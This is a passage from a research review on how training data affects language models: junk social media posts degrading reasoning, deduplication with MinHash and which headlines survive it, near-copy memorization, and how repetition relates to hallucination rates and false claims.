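Short posts might teach a model to be brief, so the team compared popular, short posts with posts chosen only for being short. Llama got 501 questions wrong after training on the popular, short posts, and it skipped its reasoning in about 375 of them. It got 402 wrong after training on the posts chosen only for length, and it skipped its reasoning in about 120. Shortness therefore explains only part of the effect.

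Factual errors in the reasoning fell from about 134 with posts that were merely short to about 59 with popular, short ones. The lower scores are therefore poor evidence that Llama had absorbed false claims from the posts. The drop doesn't show that Llama knew more, though, because a model that writes no reasoning can't make factual errors in it.

The damage was hard to undo. When Llama reviewed and revised its own answers, it made even more mistakes. After six rounds of critiques from GPT-4o-mini, it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the original model. However, GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement doesn't prove that Llama's own ability was intact.

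More training only partly repaired the damage. The researchers increased the instruction tuning to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but Llama still scored 17.3 points below the original model on ARC-Challenge with written reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER. Extra training on control posts helped less, but the researchers had only 1.2 million tokens of those. A developer trying to repair a real model could use far more clean text.

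### How much of the harm comes from clickbait

The biggest problem with the clickbait result is that it could be entirely an effect of post length. GPT-4o-mini labeled the posts under instructions to treat very brief ones as junk, and its labels had a correlation of 0.46 with the logarithm of post length, so the clickbait posts tended to be shorter than the high-quality ones. In the experiment that selected posts only by length, Llama lost 10 points on ARC-Challenge after training on short posts, slightly more than the 8.9 points it lost after training on clickbait. The study doesn't compare clickbait and sober posts of equal length.

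When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, training on the popular ones lowered Llama's score by 16.6 points. Length is unlikely to explain the drop, because it had almost no correlation with popularity. The model never saw how many likes a post had, so something in the wording must have caused the drop. The popular, short posts were angrier and more negative than their controls, but nobody has tested whether that was the cause. Repetition is an unlikely explanation because the control set contained more duplicates.

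Another possibility is that any further training would have done similar harm. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes evidence that training chatbots on a series of new tasks erodes their general ability, instruction following and safety. Xing and colleagues checked for this by training Llama on the same amount of ordinary web text from C4, and on a random sample of posts. The table shows those results beside the others.

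| What Llama 3 8B trained on | ARC-Challenge with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No posts or web text | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| High-quality posts | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Clickbait or superficial posts | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary web text from C4 | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Popular, short posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

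Xing and colleagues argue from the C4 result that further training can't explain all the harm done by popular, short posts. That seems right, since those posts did much more damage than C4 on all three tests. But training only on clickbait harmed reasoning no more than C4's ordinary web text did, which undermines the case against clickbait on that test. Clickbait looks somewhat worse than C4 on the other two tests, though on RULER it did less harm than a random sample of posts.

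The mixture with 80% clickbait scored 77.6 on ARC-Challenge, 11 points better than C4, which is hard to explain by differences in text quality. Perhaps the score depends mostly on whether a model still writes out its reasoning, and small changes in the training text can make it do so or stop. Results also changed when Xing and colleagues changed their control posts. An earlier version of their paper allowed control posts to have up to 500 reactions, and Llama scored 74.9 after training on them, compared with 72.1 in the current version.

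The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, also mattered. At ten times the usual rate, even control posts cut Llama's RULER score to 40.3, and popular, short posts cut it to 11.6. At a tenth of the usual rate, the scores were 91.9 and 87.6. Llama scored higher with the control posts each time, so popular, short posts do seem more harmful, but the amount of damage depends as much on the training settings as on the text.

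All this training used very little data. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updates similar models with 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of filtered web text, roughly 5,000 to 33,000 times as much. Harm from so little data might mean that junk text is especially damaging, or it might be a temporary effect of abruptly switching a finished chatbot to a new kind of text. Xing and colleagues say they were not trying to imitate pretraining from scratch, where the junk would be mixed with other text from the start.

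### A similar test on truthfulness

The clickbait posts in the brain rot study included conspiracy theories and misinformation, but none of the study's tests measured whether the models repeated false claims. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) did measure truthfulness after training on social media posts. It is not a replication, because it used different posts, a different model and a different training method, and did not separate clickbait from other text.

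Moltbook is a site like Reddit where AI agents write the posts. Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the titles and text of about 232,000 of these posts. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 36.6% to 23.1% after the lightest training and to 18.7% after the heaviest.

Brach and colleagues also trained the model on an equal number of Reddit posts, and its score fell to about 21% at all three strengths of training. The earlier drop may therefore not be due to the text being machine-written. They conclude that training on social media in general makes a model less truthful. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no equivalent of the C4 control. Training on ordinary articles in the same way might also have lowered the score.

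The two studies give the data-quality view some support but don't settle the question. Some kinds of social media text do seem to harm models in ways unrelated to titles. But the clearest case is short, popular posts, and a quality classifier that looks for clickbait would miss many of those, since popularity had almost no correlation with GPT-4o-mini's quality labels.

### Why this is not a test of misleading titles

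A post on X has no separate title and body. GPT-4o-mini judged each post by itself, so it could recognise a sensational style but could not check a headline against an article. For example, if Daily Health posted "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" with a link, GPT-4o-mini might label the post an unsupported assertion or well-sourced information without seeing the evidence, which is on another page.

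The study therefore can't distinguish the bad-lesson view from the context view, because the models never saw a title and a text that disagreed.

Moltbook and Reddit posts would be better material because they have titles as well as text. Brach and colleagues have released their Moltbook data. A researcher could sort those posts by whether the text supports the title, match the two groups for length and topic, and train one copy of a model on each group. The test after training would need to include summaries of weak studies.

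## How copied articles affect what a model knows and how sure it is

Web articles are often copied to other sites. Aggregators repost stories from many publishers, and content farms mass-produce cheap articles to earn advertising money. A copy may keep the original title or get a new one. Suppose nine content farms copy the coffee article from Daily Health. A model's training data could then include ten articles saying that coffee prevents migraine, all based on headache counts from the same clinic.

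Developers remove many copies of the same text before training, a step called deduplication. When the copies have different titles, usually only one title remains. Deduplication also changes how often each claim appears in the training data, and so how confident the model is likely to become in that claim.

### One text, several titles

Publishers printed the same text under different titles long before the web. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) reports that stories from news agencies and syndicates once made up more than half the content of local US newspapers. The agencies supplied the text, but each newspaper chose its own headline.

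The NEWS-COPY dataset was built from 27,210 articles that 973 newspapers printed between 1920 and 1977. Assistants grouped articles that came from the same original, however much a newspaper had shortened it, which gave 122,876 matching pairs. The dataset leaves out headlines because newspapers rarely reused them.

Silcock and colleagues then trained a program on this data and ran it on 10 million historical articles. It found about 810,000 stories that appeared more than once, with an average of 6.4 copies each. That comes to 5.2 million articles, or about half the collection.

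On the context view, a model could learn which publishers exaggerate by training on the same story under six headlines. Deduplication removes most such comparisons from the training data.

### How MinHash finds copies

A web crawl has far too many pages to compare each one with all the others. Most developers use a shortcut called MinHash, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe in detail. Their version works as follows:

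1. List every distinct sequence of five consecutive words on each page. The similarity of two pages, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear on either page.
2. Use a hash function to turn each sequence into a number that looks random, and keep only the smallest number for each page. Any sequence on the two pages is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall, so the two pages' smallest numbers match with probability s.
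3. Repeat this with 112 different hash functions and split the results into 14 groups of eight.
4. Treat two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group.

The probability that the program matches two pages is therefore

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 56% for a similarity of 0.7, 77% for 0.75 and 98.8% for 0.85.

Suppose a content farm copies a 600-word article and replaces its ten-word title with a completely different one of the same length. Both pages contain the article's 596 five-word sequences, and each title adds ten more, including those that run into the article's first words. The pages share 596 of 616 sequences, a similarity of about 0.97, so the chance that MinHash misses the match is about one in 760 million.

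The table shows the results of the same formula for other changes. For the reworded articles, the calculation assumes that the changed words are evenly spaced and ignores the titles.

| Change | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| New ten-word title on a 600-word article | 0.97 | Almost 100% |
| New ten-word title on a 64-word teaser | 0.75 | 77% |
| New ten-word title on a 30-word teaser | 0.57 | 14% |
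| One word in 40 changed in a 600-word article | 0.78 | 87% |
| One word in 20 changed in a 600-word article | 0.60 | 21% |
| One word in ten changed in a 600-word article | 0.33 | 0.2% |

Changing the title makes almost no difference to whether the program detects a copy, unless the page is very short. But the program will miss a copy if the article has been lightly reworded throughout.

### Which title survives

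If MinHash matches page A with page B and page B with page C, FineWeb's program puts all three in one group, even if A and C do not match each other. It then keeps one page from the group at random.

Suppose Daily Health had published its article under the accurate title "Coffee drinkers at one clinic had slightly fewer migraines", and the nine content farms had changed the title to "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds". If deduplication keeps one of the ten pages at random, there is a 90% chance that the page has the false title. In that case, deduplication would cut the false title from nine appearances to one, but it would also remove the only accurate title.

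Corrections can disappear in the same way. If Daily Health adds a 30-word correction to the end of its article and the farms don't update their copies, the old and new versions still have a similarity of about 0.95. MinHash treats them as duplicates, and the random choice of which version to keep may well discard the corrected one.

The members of each group have nearly the same text, so a developer could choose more carefully by using an entailment classifier to find the title that the text supports best, and keeping that one. Groups whose titles disagree would also be a good place to look for exaggeration, and a developer could find them without checking the whole crawl.

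Some developers also remove repeated passages from pages. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, describe the usual rule, which deletes any passage of at least 50 tokens that appears word for word elsewhere. Most titles are much shorter than that, so this rule would not remove a title by itself, however many sites repeated it. It could also delete a copied article but leave its new title, with no article text to check the title against. Shilov and colleagues warn more generally that deleting passages can make a document incoherent.

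### Deduplicating each crawl separately

FineWeb combines 96 Common Crawl snapshots, and many pages appear in several of them. Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, from newest to oldest. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls.

A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of the deduplicated tokens scored only slightly better on general tests than one trained on data without deduplication, a smaller gain than the researchers had expected from the cleaner data. When they deduplicated each crawl separately instead, 20 trillion tokens remained, and the resulting model matched one trained on RefinedWeb.

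Penedo and colleagues trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl. One used the text that survived deduplication across all the crawls, and the other used the text this had removed, which they first deduplicated by itself. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more adverts, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. They suggest that deduplication helps mainly by removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

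The method the researchers chose allows a false title to appear many times. It left five times as much text as deduplication across crawls, so the average passage appears about five times. A page that stayed online for years could appear dozens of times. If its publisher later corrected the title, the earlier crawls would still contain the false version. Deduplication across crawls would usually have kept the newest version, because they started with the newest crawl.

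Their tests measured general ability and were not designed to show whether this makes models learn false titles as true. Each model was also trained on less than 2% of the 20 trillion tokens. A page with 20 copies in the full set would appear, on average, only 0.35 times in such a sample. A simulation by Penedo and colleagues also showed that small training runs contain few of the repeats found in a large one.

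### Copies that escape

Pairs of copies in the NEWS-COPY articles were on average only 23% similar, measured by five-word sequences. FineWeb's program would match about one in 9,000 pairs with that similarity. Much of the difference comes from newspapers shortening stories and from software misreading old print. Web copies don't have misread print, so they should be easier to match.

Silcock and colleagues tested this on RealNews, a set of about 13 million online news articles within C4. They compared a hashing program with a neural embedding model.

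| Method | Articles found in duplicate groups | Wrong groups in a sample that only this method found |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing | 81,994 | 44% |
| Neural model | 902,019 | 20% |

The neural model's total is about 7% of the collection. The share of copies in the original crawl is probably higher, because C4's builders had already removed repeated three-line passages. The hashing program also used a stricter test than FineWeb's, so it might have found more than 81,994 with FineWeb's settings.

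Silcock and colleagues mention news aggregators as a source of the missed copies, since aggregators often make small edits before reposting a story. If a content farm had a language model reword every sentence, a hashing program would have even fewer sequences to match.

Many of the neural model's mistakes on RealNews were updated versions of a story, so neural deduplication might treat a correction as another copy. Accuracy also depends on how the model is trained. On NEWS-COPY, where perfect grouping scores 100, the specially trained model scored 91.5, hashing scored 73.7, and a general-purpose similarity model scored about 70. A general-purpose model may also place a claim and its denial close together, which E5's training encourages.

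### What near-copies add to a model's memory

Repetition makes a model much more likely to reproduce a text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* found that models trained on the original data produced about ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data, according to a review by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. Silcock and colleagues cite another study in which models reproduced passages 1,000 times more often if they appeared ten times in the training data than if they appeared once.

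Those results mostly concern exact or nearly exact copies. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of looser copies. They wrote artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each, and continued pretraining four small models on text that included them. They then tested how reliably the models' probabilities revealed which passages had been in the training data, and compared the result with the effect of exact copies. If ten altered copies had the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy would count as 0.6 of an exact copy.

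- Copies with 10% of their tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model.
- Copies with half their tokens replaced still counted as 0.13 to 0.19.
- Paraphrases by other language models counted as 0.13 to 0.34, and more if they kept more of the original wording.

Across the different kinds of alteration, the researchers report that an altered copy has up to 0.8 times the effect of an exact copy. That figure is close to the maximum, and most rewritten articles would probably have much less effect.

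The first result is still a problem for deduplication. By the earlier calculation, changing one word in ten hides a 600-word article from FineWeb's program almost every time. If whole articles behave like these short passages, the hidden copy would add about 60% as much to the model's memorization of the text as an exact copy would.

Such near-copies are common even after deduplication. Shilov and colleagues studied 100 passages that each appeared about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a public dataset whose builders had removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each passage also had about 3,000 near-copies within ten token edits and more than 20,000 within 50. These passages were unusual because they were chosen for being repeated so often, and many near-copies on the web come from templates. For example, a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes had almost the same wording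 apart from the names and a few details.

The measure shows how well a model has memorized wording, but a model can learn a claim without memorizing any sentence that makes it. "Coffee prevents migraine, study finds" and "Your morning cup could stop those headaches" have no words in common. Repeating the second title in the training data would do little to help a model recite the first, but both could teach it the same false claim.

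*FICTIONALQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that models learn facts better from varied wording. The researchers had GPT-4o invent events, describe each one in a structured list of facts, and turn each list into news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries, social media feeds and corporate documents. They trained models on either the lists or the varied documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the events.

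Models trained on the lists memorized them almost perfectly but improved least on the questions, while models trained on the varied documents improved more. A false claim that content farms reword in many ways might therefore be more likely to appear in a model's answers than one they copy exactly. If so, the copies that deduplication misses would be especially harmful.

The experiment is only weak evidence for this. There were far fewer lists than documents, so the models saw each list many more times, and the lists and documents differed in repetition as well as variety. The models also improved on questions about invented events that were missing from their training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that some of the gain came from learning the general style of the documents, and they couldn't separate this effect from learning the facts.

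### The Kalai-Vempala bound

Copying also affects how often a model invents facts. The theorem behind Kalai and Vempala's argument about birthdays can be written in words as

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − two small terms

and in symbols as

f ≥ MF − Mis(g, p) − 3e⁻ᵐ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

f is the share of the model's generated statements that are false. MF is the number of facts that appear exactly once in training, divided by n, the total number of training statements. The distribution g gives each statement's probability under the model, and p gives its probability in the source of the training data. The number m is larger when true statements are rarer among plausible ones, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million training statements and δ at 1%, the last term is only about 0.006.

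If 300 of 1,000 training statements are facts that appear once, the monofact rate is 30%. If miscalibration is 0.05, at least 25% of what the model generates will be false, ignoring the small terms.

In the theorem, miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from how often statements occur in the source, whereas calibration in the ordinary sense compares confidence with how often claims are right. Miscalibration is calculated by grouping statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then comparing each group's total probability with its frequency in the source. Suppose the model gives one group a total probability of 10%, but those statements make up only 4% of the source. That group adds half the difference, 0.03, to the miscalibration. The model must underrate the other groups by the same total, so they add at least another 0.03.

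The theorem also assumes that each training statement is drawn independently from the source, and copying breaks this assumption. If a content farm copied every page in a crawl exactly once, no fact would appear only once, and the monofact rate would fall to zero. But the copies would add no new facts, so a low monofact rate in a dataset full of copies is a poor reason to expect fewer invented facts.

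### Repeating examples on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how these quantities are related. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it. The models were trained on real film records, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to 50%.

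One experiment held the monofact rate (the share of facts that appear only once in the training data) fixed and gave some training examples extra weight. This made the models overconfident about those examples and increased miscalibration. Giving extra weight to only 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The effect disappeared when every example got the same extra weight, because their relative weights were unchanged. Copying by a content farm should likewise have no such effect if it copies every article equally.

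In their language model experiment, Miao and Kearns wrote biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. They trained T5-Small, an early language model, on a sample with a monofact rate of about 28%. Two-thirds of the way through training, they began repeating 5% of the examples ten times.

The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. On questions about particular facts, such as somebody's birthday, the model was about as accurate as just before the change. A model that continued with ordinary training became slightly more accurate on these questions but hallucinated more when it wrote freely.

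Miao and Kearns explain that repetition concentrates the model's output on statements it is confident about. This can lower the hallucination rate without teaching the model anything. A model that only recited one true biography would have a hallucination rate of zero, but it would be useless. They warn that repetition may make a model bring up the repeated facts too often.

The 40% figure also depends on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, early repetition reduced hallucination by only 8–10%, and late repetition increased it. Most current chatbots generate text in the same way as GPT-2, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide, if either applies to models so much larger. The experiments also involved fine-tuning on short, artificial biographies.

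Miao and Kearns show that some repetition can help, at least in small models, and argue that their results challenge the practice of removing duplicates everywhere. But they repeated examples they knew to be true, while on the web, content farms choose which articles to copy. Farms presumably favour stories that attract clicks, so exaggerated titles may be more common among the copies than among the originals.

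### When the repeated statement is false

The bound assumes that the training data contains only true statements, and the title "Coffee prevents migraine" is false. The mathematics would still hold if every statement in the source were counted as true. But a hallucination would then mean a statement that appears on no page, and a model that repeated the false title would be correct by definition.

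Suppose 40% of a model's statements are false, and the model invented all of the false ones. Repetition could cut the invented share by 40%, to 24% of all statements, and repeated statements would make up the other 16 points.

| Share of the repeated statements that are false | Invented falsehoods | Copied falsehoods | Total false output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0% | 24% |
| A quarter | 24% | 4% | 28% |
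| Half | 24% | 8% | 32% |
| All | 24% | 16% | 40% |

If the repeated statements were all false titles, the model would be no more truthful than before. It could be less truthful, because repeated statements probably replace some true statements as well as invented ones. But a test that counted any statement that appeared on the web as correct would measure 24% false output in every row.

The K2 Team's policy of repeating better documents would also repeat the coffee article's false title if a quality classifier gave the article a high score.

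Miao and Kearns's biographies would be a good way to test this. A researcher could change one fact, such as a person's hometown, in only some of the repeated biographies. Counting copied and invented errors separately would then show whether the drop in invented errors made up for the rise in copied ones.

### How sure a model should be after ten copies

Ten sites with the same false title provide no more evidence than one if nine of them copied the first. Suppose a source is right about a yes-or-no claim 80% of the time, and the claim starts at even odds. One report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, which raises the probability to 80%, and nine copies of that report should leave it at 80%. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 64, for a probability of 98.5%.

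Next-token training has no step for this adjustment. If a crawl contains ten copies of the coffee title and one page that denies it, a model that matched their frequencies would give the false claim a probability of 91%. Churina and colleagues' models followed frequency less closely, but repetition still influenced them.

Deduplication can correct the count if it recognises the copies. If it reduces the ten coffee pages to one, the crawl has one page for the claim and one against, and a model that matches those frequencies gives the claim a probability of 50%. But deduplication misses reworded copies, which stay in the data and look like independent reports. A model that has learned to trust claims that many sources agree on could then become more confident in a false title because content farms reworded the article they copied.

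Recording where each text came from would help with copies that deduplication misses. Web addresses alone would not be enough, since ten content farms that copy the same article all have different addresses. A developer would need to know which article each farm copied, and could then keep the reworded versions but weight them together as one article in training.
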